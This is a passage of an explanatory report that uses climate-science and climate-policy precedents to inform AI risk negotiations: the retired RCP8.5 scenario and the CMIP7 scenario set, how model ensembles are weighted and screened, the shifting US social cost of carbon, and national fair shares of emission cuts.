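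In one of Schmidt's examples, researchers ran ice-sheet models under RCP8.5 and under a low pathway, and even with RCP8.5 none of the models melted Greenland's ice as fast as it was actually melting. When a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated input can produce a more realistic output. Very high scenarios also let scientists study a world 3°C or 4°C warmer, which few model runs reach otherwise. But Schmidt agrees that consultants and banks have treated such projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely. A useful count would separate the scientific uses from the uses in prediction and planning, since only the latter depend on how probable the scenario is.

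Criticism of the inputs began well before 2026. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked readers of *Nature* to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. By then modelers were running RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. A technical chapter of that report noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was now considered low, but the scenario remained in the report's main results.

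### Seven scenarios in 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the scenarios that climate modelers will run for the IPCC's next assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emission trends.

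In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) used a simple climate model to estimate the warming in each new scenario. Full climate models may give somewhat different results from the same emissions.

| Scenario | Assumption | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
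| High-to-low | Strong cuts begin in the second half of the century | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Cuts begin around 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more, then large-scale carbon removal lowers it | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

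Annual emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in the High scenario, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. In Hausfather's calculations, warming ranges from 1.5°C to 4.7°C across the old scenarios and from 1.6°C to 3.3°C across the new ones, a range about half as wide. The lowest old scenarios assumed that emissions would fall quickly after 2020, which did not happen, and even the Very low scenario now reaches about 1.8°C in mid-century before cooling. Despite the lower emissions ceiling, the High scenario could bring more than 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

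Researchers again ran the process. About 80 advisers from around the world commented on a draft, and two open reviews followed. Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and concede that this is a subjective judgment. They still decline to give probabilities, because the methods for estimating them depend on choices that many other researchers don't share. They expect the High and Very low scenarios to seem less likely than those in between, because they designed both to reach the limits of what is plausible. This is a rough grading of the scenarios by likelihood, but they leave any formal grading to later research.

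### Never plausible, or no longer plausible

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, has long criticized RCP8.5 and argues that it was always implausible. He wrote, in a passage that a reader quoted under Schmidt's post, that a scenario requiring five times the world's proven coal reserves is "not plausible by any standard". In 2022 Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie argued that plausible scenarios lead to between 2°C and 3°C of warming by 2100.

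In the Associated Press fact check *Trump distorts recent revisions of scientific projections of global warming* (2026), nine of ten climate scientists interviewed said the scenario had been unlikely but plausible when it first came out. Detlef van Vuuren called it a relevant "low-probability high-risk scenario". He lives in the Netherlands, which is vulnerable to flooding, and wouldn't want his government to plan only for the best guess.

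Hausfather and colleagues concede part of Pielke's case. The new Medium scenario, in the preliminary version they used, produces about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5. They argue that RCP8.5 is the wrong starting point for measuring progress, and instead compare the Medium scenario with the average of published scenarios without climate policy, which is about 3.5°C. By that measure, policy and technology account for about 0.7°C of the difference, and the remaining 1°C is there because RCP8.5 was a high choice to begin with. Their estimate also has a weakness, because an average of published scenarios, like a 90th percentile, is not a forecast. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

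The coal argument also depends on what counts as available. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so they can grow if prices rise or technology improves. A scenario can exceed today's reserves and still be possible, but one that needs several times as much is harder to believe. The same question applies to the new set. In a comment under Schmidt's post, Pielke quotes van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledging that fossil fuel use in their High scenario is also considerably larger than estimated reserves.

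### The White House and the retired scenario

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), had taken up the criticism a year before the revision. It cites federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of using scientific information in a highly misleading way. It objects to the scenario's coal assumptions and cites scientists' warnings against presenting it as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had made much the same complaint in *Nature*, but they added that the need to limit warming doesn't depend on the worst case. By contrast, the White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), that agencies had relied on RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry. Pielke (2025) calls the scenario "implausibly extreme" in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?*, but even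 he thought the order's description of it fell short of a gold standard.

Under the order, agency staff must be transparent about how likely their scenarios are, and may rely on highly unlikely ones only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Because the designers of climate scenarios give no likelihoods, the agencies have to supply their own. A political appointee in each agency oversees complaints that staff have broken the rules. Lempert and colleagues reported in 2004 that advocates of probabilities feared this outcome, in which decision-makers make politically motivated estimates because experts have offered none.

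On May 16, 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In the same post, he accused Democrats of using climate fears to push bad energy policies and fund bogus research (Fox News, *Trump celebrates after UN climate committee moves away from its most extreme…*). In November, after the COP31 climate talks failed, he wrote that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" the science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that the IPCC had done none of this and that Trump was probably distorting the new set of scenarios.

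Trump treated one scenario from a range as the United Nations' forecast, and he treated a judgment about what is plausible in 2026 as an admission that the scenario had been wrong in 2011. He credited the IPCC with a decision that other scientists had made. He also didn't mention that the revision had removed the most hopeful scenarios, at the bottom of the range, as well. Schmidt points out that researchers had planned the update for years, as they had for each earlier round of simulations.

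Hausfather and colleagues found the attack ironic because the new High scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policy and that clean energy spreads more slowly, and Trump's administration supports both. A government can therefore dismiss a high-emissions scenario as unrealistic while making it more likely. This complicates any test for strategic inputs, because parties partly control some of the inputs they state. Negotiators would need to know whether a state's low figure is a prediction or a promise it is willing to keep.

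### What an earlier plausibility rating would have changed

Suppose that in 2011 RCP8.5 had come with the grade "unlikely but possible", which is roughly how most of the scientists the Associated Press interviewed now describe it. Ice-sheet modelers could have kept using it, because they needed a strong input whether or not it was probable. A bank could have used it as a forecast only by ignoring the grade. The grade would have helped most where people mistook a scenario at the top of the range for one in the middle.

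However, the designers of RCP8.5 had already said that it was at the high end, and many users missed or ignored this. The IPCC's remark in a technical chapter in 2021 came too late to affect the simulations and was easy to overlook. A rating would probably have needed to be attached to the scenario's name, so that every chart and table repeated it. The new names are an improvement, since "High" is easier to understand than "8.5", but they still don't indicate how likely a scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium isn't a "most likely" scenario, but some users will surely treat it as one.

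A stronger argument for ratings is that they can be updated quickly. Schmidt complains that it seems to take a decade to update the scenarios, and would like annual revisions. A panel could lower a grade in an afternoon without rerunning any climate model. If a panel had downgraded RCP8.5 after the 2017 paper on coal, or after the *Nature* article in 2020, readers would have had a formal warning six to nine years before the replacement came out.

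The political benefit is less certain. An official grade of "unlikely" from 2011 would have made it harder to present the 2026 revision as an admission of error, but a downgrade in 2020 could have produced the same posts six years earlier. Under the 2025 order, a low grade might also have given officials a reason to leave severe cases out of flood planning, where they matter most. A rating would have to cover both how likely each scenario is and what it is suitable for.

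People would also have to agree on the grade. Pielke would have rejected RCP8.5 from the start, while most of the scientists in the fact check would have kept it as a remote possibility. Governments would have brought their own interests, since a coal exporter and a low-lying island have different reasons to care about the top of the range. Whaling nations have agreed on such grades for rival hypotheses about whale stocks, but governments never had to do so for the IPCC's scenarios.

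## Climate model ensembles and the weighting of their members

Even governments that agreed on an emissions scenario would not know how much warming to expect, because climate models respond differently to the same gases. They don't have to pick one model, because since the 1990s the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has asked modeling centers around the world to run the same experiments and publish the results. For years, the IPCC gave every model in this ensemble equal weight. It stopped doing so for global temperature in its Sixth Assessment, because too many of the newest models warmed faster than other evidence supported.

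### The same inputs in many models

*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for the current round. Every center must run a few baseline experiments, including one that keeps the conditions of 1850 unchanged for centuries, one that suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide, and one that simulates the climate from 1850 to 2021. Centers can add optional experiments, including the future scenarios described in the previous section. The project supplies common inputs for greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, sunlight and land use, and a public archive holds the results in a standard format. Some models take carbon dioxide emissions as an input and calculate how much stays in the air, while others take the concentration as an input.

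The safeguard for AI talks instead uses one model structure with many sets of inputs. Climate scientists do the same in a *perturbed physics ensemble*, where they run one model many times with different settings for uncertain quantities. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, points out that all the results still depend on that model's structure. If the model has no carbon cycle, for example, no choice of settings will show how uncertain the carbon cycle is. The cyberattack formula has the same limitation because it assumes independent steps whatever the inputs.

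An ensemble of different models may not reveal a mistake that they all share. Dunne and colleagues report that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at or beyond the edge of the range from the previous round of models. The western Pacific has warmed strongly and the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, while the models on average produce the opposite pattern. A government that took the ensemble's range as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong about these oceans.

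### Why counting models misleads

If 18% of the models in an ensemble pass some level of warming, we can conclude that the chance of passing it is 18% only if the models are a random sample of all the plausible ones. Knutti writes that the sample is neither random nor systematic, because anyone can contribute a model.

He suspects the range may be too narrow. Most groups submit only their best model, they calibrate their models to the same observations, and none tries to produce extreme behavior. For quantities that nobody can measure directly, modelers may also feel more comfortable with results close to those of other groups. States in AI talks would often have an incentive to submit extreme inputs, so their range could be too wide.

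Another problem is that climate models are not fully independent, because modelers share code, data and expertise. Knutti compares this to checking the weather before a garden party. A second newspaper's forecast adds little to the first, since newspapers take their forecasts from the same few weather models. Knutti cites research suggesting that the roughly 25 models in CMIP's third phase behaved like only five to ten independent ones.

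The IPCC noted in 2007 that averaging models improves a forecast to the extent that their errors are independent. If 25 models had independent errors of similar size, scattered around the truth, the typical error of their average would be a fifth of a single model's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of models. If the 25 were equivalent to only five to ten independent models, the typical error would be 32% to 45% of a single model's, and an analyst who treated all 25 as independent would claim about twice as much precision as the ensemble offers.

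Near-copies can also move the average itself. Suppose three unrelated models project 2°C, 3°C and 5°C of warming. Their average is 3.3°C, and one model in three exceeds 4°C. The developers of the third model then submit three more versions of it, which project 4.8°C, 5.0°C and 5.2°C:

*(2 + 3 + 5 + 4.8 + 5.0 + 5.2) ÷ 6 ≈ 4.2°C*

The average has risen by almost a degree, and four models in six now exceed 4°C, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

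The real ensemble contains many such related models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) presents a family tree of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. They came from 38 modeling centers, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), but Kuma identifies only 12 main families. *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks’* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) shows that one family, labeled CCM, grew from 3 model configurations in CMIP's third phase to 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth.

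One remedy is to weight by family. If each family in the example gets a third of the weight, however many versions it contains, the average returns to 3.3°C. Kuma finds that models in the same family often have similar climate properties, and that weighting by family explains part of the difference in warming between the fifth-phase and sixth-phase models.

However, related models don't always give similar results. Dunne and colleagues cite CESM2 and NorESM2-LM, which have nearly the same atmospheric code. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, CESM2 projects 5.2°C of eventual warming and NorESM2-LM projects 2.5°C, which put them near opposite ends of the sixth phase's range. Averaging the pair to count them as one model would give 3.85°C, which neither produces. An AI negotiator would face a similar choice about whether to combine inputs if five allied states submitted nearly identical ones.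 The states might have copied one ministry's figures or reached them separately, and the negotiator couldn't tell which from the figures alone.

### The hot models of the sixth phase

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the planet eventually warms after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a group of climate scientists report that 18% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase had a sensitivity above 5°C, and that more than a quarter of the models were more sensitive than any in the fifth phase.

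Other evidence suggested that climate sensitivity was lower. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined observed temperatures, reconstructions of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and estimated a 66% chance that sensitivity was between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment adopted a similar likely range, 2.5°C to 4°C. The most sensitive models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

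The IPCC therefore stopped relying on the simple average for its global temperature projections. It combined three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming, then added a simpler model tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the simple average, depending on the scenario.

This solved the problem for global temperature and sea level, but not for researchers studying rainfall or heat waves in one region. They still had to use the models directly, and many kept averaging all of them. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and his co-authors urged them to stop. The group explained in Carbon Brief that researchers could keep only models whose *transient climate response*, a measure of shorter-term warming, falls between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This drops 40% of the models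 and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections. Screening by climate sensitivity has a similar effect but drops 60%.

Their other suggestion keeps every model. Researchers can ask what the climate is like in each model when it reaches 2°C of warming, whether that happens in 2045 or 2070, rather than what it will be like in 2100. They then estimate separately when the world will reach 2°C. AI negotiators could likewise ask what damage a system with a specified capability could do, and separately estimate when developers will build it. States that disagree about timelines might still agree about the damage.

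Hausfather's group wanted to keep the hot models. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, so these models are useful for studying severe but unlikely outcomes. But there were too many of them, which raised both the average and the range. An extreme emissions scenario can make this worse. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* describes a projection of mass extinction in the oceans, an outcome considered extremely unlikely, under a high-emissions scenario with about 5°C of warming by 2100 and 18°C by 2300.

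Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. Work cited by Dunne and colleagues gives their position some support, finding that many highly sensitive models score very well on other measures. Hausfather's group concede that future drought in the North American southwest has little to do with a model's sensitivity, so researchers studying that drought could lose good models by screening by sensitivity. It therefore makes more sense to screen models for a particular question than to declare some good and the rest bad.

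### Open entry in the seventh phase

More than 100 models officially contributed to the sixth phase. Dunne and colleagues considered choosing the models for the seventh in advance, partly to save computing time, but decided against it. A model's response to future emissions is unknown until someone runs it. The choice would also depend heavily on the measure used, since two models can agree about warming and differ about rain. Adding measures doesn't solve this, because it makes differences in overall performance less significant and the weights more arbitrary.

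CMIP will instead test the models after they enter the ensemble. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that will compare each model's results with observations soon after a center publishes them, and post the comparisons on a public website. The software isn't meant to rank the models directly, and users can decide which ones suit their purpose. When the paper came out in August 2026, centers were still finalizing the new generation of models, so it was too early to know whether the next ensemble would also project too much warming.

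The operator of an AI risk model could similarly accept every state's inputs and publish the same set of checks beside each column of results. Readers would then have some evidence about which columns to trust. The states would still have to agree on the checks, but they would not first have to agree on a grade for each column.

### Mitigation scenarios and who supplies them

The Sixth Assessment also drew on a large database of mitigation scenarios, which describe how the world might cut its emissions. Modeling teams submitted more than 3,000. About 1,700 passed the IPCC's vetting, and about 1,200 of those had enough detail for the IPCC to estimate their warming. The vetting mainly compared a scenario's figures for recent emissions and energy use with the historical record, so a scenario with the right emissions for 2019 could still pass with almost any assumptions about 2050.

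Double counting is even easier with scenario databases than with climate models. A team that varies one assumption 50 times can submit 50 scenarios, and a few teams, mostly at institutes in rich countries, supplied a large share of the database. If most of the scenarios that meet a temperature target rely on some technology, the reason may only be that the most prolific teams' models tend to select it. Céline Guivarch and colleagues warned in 2022 against treating such collections as statistical samples.

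Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues object that the scenarios all build in unequal development, with incomes and energy use per person in much of Africa and Asia remaining far below those of rich countries for decades. The scenarios from 2000 had drawn the opposite complaint, that poor countries caught up too quickly. Modelers can reply that many of the newer pathways cut emissions wherever it is cheapest and leave open who pays, so rich countries could finance cuts elsewhere. The IPCC also cautioned that most of the models make no explicit assumptions about global equity. But neither reply changes the incomes in the scenarios. A government that rejects those incomes would need scenarios that start from different assumptions about development, because giving each modeling team equal weight wouldn't fix the problem.

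### Screening without a past record

Climate scientists could identify the hot models because they had a record of past warming to check them against. That check is not fully decisive, because modelers often tune their models to the same observations that they later use to test them. Knutti also notes that models match past warming with different combinations of climate sensitivity and cooling from aerosols, the tiny particles in polluted air. If greenhouse gases cause 1.5°C of warming in one model and aerosols offset 0.5°C, while the figures in another are 1.1°C and 0.1°C, both reproduce 1°C of past warming but will project different amounts of warming once the air gets cleaner.

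Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable record, and the forecasting tournament gave little reason to use short-term accuracy as a substitute. Knutti's more modest suggestion may apply better to AI risk. He thinks dropping a few very poor models, such as those that violate conservation of mass, is less controversial than agreeing on the best one.

In the table of two imaginary states, State A's inputs imply four successful attacks a year (50 attackers × 4 attempts × 2%), and State B's imply 200. If investigators confirmed a dozen such attacks in each of several years, State A would have to revise its figures or explain why those years were unusual. The same count would be weaker evidence against State B, which could answer that most attacks go undetected. The count also would not settle how much damage the worst attacks do, the input that mattered most to State A's result in the swap test.

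## The US social cost of carbon under successive administrations

Before a US agency issues a major regulation, it has to compare the benefits with the costs. For a rule that cuts greenhouse gas emissions, this means putting a price on the warming damage that the rule prevents. Since 2010 federal agencies have used prices from $1 to $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the current administration tells them not to use one. In 2017 a new government with opposite policies kept its predecessor's models and changed two inputs, which is close to what the parties to an AI agreement might do, although the two administrations weren't negotiating with each other.

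### Damage and the discount rate

The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It includes changes in harvests, health, flood damage and energy bills. As the National Academies explain, analysts run a model of the climate and the economy with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide, then calculate the difference in damage for each later year.

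Much of that damage is far in the future, so analysts convert it into today's money with a *discount rate*, the percentage they take off a value for each year of delay. At 3%, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth $100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about $5.20 today. At 2% it is worth $13.80, and at 7% only 12 cents. A regulator using 2% would spend about 120 times as much to prevent that damage as one using 7%.

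### Forty-five results and four official values

In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily by giving no dollar value to the emissions that a fuel economy rule would prevent. Agencies then chose their own figures, which ranged from $0 to $159 a tonne, and differed on whether to count damage outside the United States. The Obama administration set up a working group in 2009 to produce one set of values for all agencies.

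For its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon ran three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) on five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions. It discounted future damage at 2.5, 3 and 5%, which produced 45 sets of results. The group considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but found too little evidence to do so rigorously, so it weighted all models and scenarios equally.

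For a tonne emitted in 2010, the average estimates were $5 at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%, in 2007 dollars. A fourth value, $65, was the 95th percentile at 3% and represented unexpectedly severe damage. The group treated $21 as the central value but urged agencies to consider all four.

It also published the average for each combination of model, scenario and rate. Averaging those figures over the five scenarios shows how much the choice of model matters.

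| Model | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| **All three** | **$4.7** | **$21.4** | **$35.1** |

FUND's result at a 5% discount rate is negative because, in that model, moderate warming and extra carbon dioxide help some farmers and cut some heating bills, and the high rate gives little weight to later harm. Without FUND, the central value would have been $29. The headline values alone do not show this. USEA's *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon* describes the official figures as hard to interpret because the government averaged over so many things.

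Critics attacked the discount rates from both sides. Johnson and Hope (2012), in *The social cost of carbon in U.S. regulatory impact analyses*, report the criticism that the rates were too high for damage to later generations. The Institute for Energy Research, which advocates free energy markets, complained that the government had broken its own rules by leaving out a 7% rate and values for domestic damage.

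### Official values since 2010

The table gives the main official values for a tonne emitted in 2020. US prices rose by a little less than a quarter between 2007 and 2020, so inflation explains only a small part of the changes.

| Set in | Value per tonne | Prices of | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | 2007 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2016 (update) | $50 | 2018 | Worldwide | 3% |
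| 2017 (interim) | $7 or $1 | 2018 | United States | 3% or 7% |
| 2021 (interim) | $51 | 2020 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2023 (Environmental Protection Agency) | $190 | 2020 | Worldwide | About 2% |
| Since 2025 | None | | | |

The rise between 2010 and 2016 came mostly from newer versions of the three models. The Biden administration restored the 2016 values in 2021, adjusted for inflation. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published higher values in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Is About to Get Much More Expensive* attributes most of the increase to a lower discount rate and newer science. The EPA's values are higher for later emissions, at $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $308 for one emitted in 2050.

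### Two inputs changed in 2017

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its values. His executive order directed agencies to follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's general 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, particularly on the discount rate and whether to count damage abroad. EPA then produced interim values that counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

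The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the old and new values in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). At a 3% discount rate, counting only domestic damage lowered the value from $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7% then lowered it to about $1. Each change reduced the value roughly sevenfold, though rounding to whole dollars makes the second ratio imprecise.

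In a supplementary analysis, EPA also ran this swap test in the other direction, counting worldwide damage again but keeping the 3% rate. The values for emissions between 2025 and 2035 came to $55 to $66 a tonne, the same range as the working group's. This is good evidence that the change in scope explained the whole difference at that rate.

### Whose damage counts

How much of the damage occurs inside the United States is a factual question, but it is hard to answer. In 2010 the working group put the domestic share at between 7% and 23% of the global total. The lower figures came from FUND, and the highest came from assuming that every country loses the same fraction of its income. EPA's $7 is 14% of $50, well inside that range. A defender of the 2017 value could therefore cite the working group, which the president had disbanded, although the group had called its range "approximate, provisional,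 and highly speculative".

EPA officials told GAO that the models left out indirect effects that matter for a domestic estimate. For example, damage in other countries could affect the United States through migration or political instability. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that a good domestic estimate was feasible in principle but that existing methods could not produce one.

Better models can't settle whether to count damage to people outside the United States. Under Circular A-4, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. Texas officials argued that a global figure can make a rule look worthwhile even if it costs Americans more than they gain. The working group responded to objections like this by arguing that emissions cause damage everywhere and that the United States can't solve the problem alone. It did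 not give extra weight to losses in poor countries, which would have been closer to the fairness principles that governments use to divide up emission cuts.

Self-interest can support counting either domestic or global damage. Suppose each tonne of emissions does $5 of damage in each of ten identical countries, and cutting a tonne costs $20. A country that counts only its own damage will refuse to cut, because it would pay $20 to save $5. But if all ten cut a tonne, each pays $20 and avoids $50 of damage. Canadian officials made a similar argument when they adopted the US global values: if every country counted only domestic damage, much of the harm would appear in nobody's analysis. Montana's utility regulator objected that other large emitters had made only "anemic global commitments", which would leave Americans paying while others took a free ride. They disagree partly about how other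 countries will behave, and evidence could bear on that.

The same problem would arise with AI. A state that counts only harm within its borders will report a lower risk than one that counts harm everywhere, even if they agree on every fact about the technology. If the table of results doesn't show whose harm each estimate counts, readers may mistake the gap for a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

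### The case for high and low rates

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* notes that there is no consensus on the right discount rate. The main argument for a high rate is that money spent on cutting emissions could earn a return elsewhere. Circular A-4 estimates that private capital in the United States earns about 7% a year before tax. Money invested at that rate could in principle compensate future people for climate damage with some left over, but nobody is required to set it aside for them.

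Circular A-4 recommends a discount rate of 7% for rules that mainly displace private investment and 3% for rules that mainly affect consumption. The working group left out 7% because its models already expressed climate damage as lost consumption. It included 5%, roughly the after-tax return on risky investments, in case climate damage tends to be worst when the economy is doing well.

Those who favor low rates often start from ethics. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give people's welfare less weight because they live later. Future people also can't take part in today's decisions. Ramsey's formula shows how this view affects the rate:

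*discount rate = pure time preference + (value of equality × economic growth)*

Pure time preference means valuing welfare less just because it comes later. The value of equality, as used here, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If growth makes our descendants richer than us, a dollar of damage hurts them less than it would hurt us, so even someone with no pure time preference may discount future damage.

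The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for pure time preference and 1 for the value of equality in his 2006 review of climate economics. William Nordhaus, who created DICE, used 1.5% and 2. If both expect growth of 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2.1% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. The $100 of damage in 100 years is then worth about $12.50 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's, although they agree about the damage and growth.

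The working group pointed out that Stern's original assumptions, taken literally, imply that people should save 93% of their income. Stern replied that allowing for technical progress lowers the figure. People who prefer market rates think the government has no good reason to use a philosopher's preferences instead of the ones people reveal when they save and borrow. The other side can reply that a person's saving decisions reveal little about what that person owes to strangers in 2150.

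Another argument for low rates doesn't depend on ethics. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 7%, and will stay there for a century. The $100 is then worth either $13.80 or 12 cents, for an average of $6.96. A constant rate of 2.7%, well below the midpoint of 4.5%, gives the same value. This is why the working group included 2.5%, and one reason some economists want the rate to decline over time, as it does in British government guidance.

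A single discount rate in a table of inputs therefore combines a testable forecast of economic growth with at least one value judgment. Listing the value judgment separately would be better, as with Carlsmith's catastrophe premise.

### Auditors and judges

GAO published its comparison in June 2020, more than three years after the executive order. By then agencies had used the interim values to justify weaker rules on power plants and on methane from public land. GAO recommended that the budget office put someone in charge of updating the method, but it did not say which scope or rate was correct. Budget office staff told GAO that Circular A-4 gives agencies wide latitude to choose both.

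Courts have been more willing to rule on whether to count worldwide or only domestic damage. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the Energy Department's use of worldwide damage in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In July 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the weaker methane rule, partly because the Bureau of Land Management had relied on the domestic values. The judge held that a president can withdraw an estimate but can't change the best available science by order. The Institute for Policy Integrity, which supports the global values, lists a court's rejection of the Trump administration's approach among the main events in the metric's history.

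Opponents of the higher values had less success in court. In February 2022 a judge in Louisiana barred agencies from using the restored $51, but an appeals court suspended the order within weeks and later ruled that the states that sued lacked standing. None of these courts chose a discount rate. Judges mostly ask whether an agency has explained its decision and considered the evidence, and an agency can do both using either a 3% or a 7% rate.

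### What publication achieved

Publishing the method made the 2017 change easy to trace. The executive order referred to the two inputs, and anyone with the models could check their effect. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, named the same two adjustments as GAO. GAO also identified nine states that had called for using the earlier federal values and none that used the new ones. This is only modest evidence that exposing the new inputs discredited them, because states that price carbon at all tend to want strong climate policy.

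Exposure did not stop the change, though. EPA printed results that counted worldwide damage beside its domestic ones, but did not base its decision on them. The administration also had a respectable source, Circular A-4, for its 3% and 7% discount rates and its domestic focus. The working group could cite the same circular, which lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. Each set of inputs favored the policies of the government that chose it, but neither was far enough outside accepted practice for a critic to prove bad faith.

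EPA made its 2023 values even easier to check by publishing code, replication files, public comments and a peer review, but this did not protect them either. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again. In May his acting regulatory chief told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, and predicted that cases requiring one would be "few to none" (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). In those cases agencies must follow the 2003 circular, as in 2017. If an appeals court requires a money value, they are to ask the Justice Department about their options for not applying the ruling more widely.

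Clark justified this by citing eight sources of uncertainty, including future growth, population, technology and the discount rate. The working group had discussed most of these in 2010 and responded by publishing a range. A party to AI talks could make the same argument against any table of results, and it would be more persuasive if the range were wider. But when an agency gives an effect no dollar value, the effect counts as zero in the total of costs and benefits, which is lower than any of the four values from 2010.

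The administration has since begun to remove the rules that the values supported. In February 2026, EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with vehicle standards that depended on it. In September, it repealed its carbon standards for power plants. Zycher (2026) reports in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration announced plans in late October to rescind the 2024 methane rule for oil and gas, for which EPA had prepared its $190 estimate.

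EPA expects the vehicle repeal to save Americans money. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack estimate that the repeal will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. The price of carbon may not explain the whole disagreement, because such estimates also depend on fuel prices and the cost of cars. In 2017 an outsider could replace EPA's carbon inputs with the earlier ones and see what changed, but when an agency follows the 2025 guidance, there is no official carbon value to replace.

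## National fair shares of emission cuts under rival principles

At the United Nations climate talks, governments have to divide the work of cutting emissions. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and repeated the phrase in the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities* points out that no climate agreement lists benchmarks for measuring responsibilities or capabilities.

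Researchers have calculated each country's fair share of emission cuts under several fairness principles. *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, 2018) notes that countries tend to support whichever principle suits them. These calculations are a closer precedent for AI talks than the IPCC's emissions scenarios because readers can see which country gains from each principle.

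### Four ways to divide a budget

Suppose two countries can emit 100 more units of carbon dioxide between them. Country A has 20% of the people and produces 60% of current emissions.

Under *equal emissions per person*, A gets 20 and B gets 80. The argument is that everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, object that people have unequal needs and unequal access to other sources of energy.

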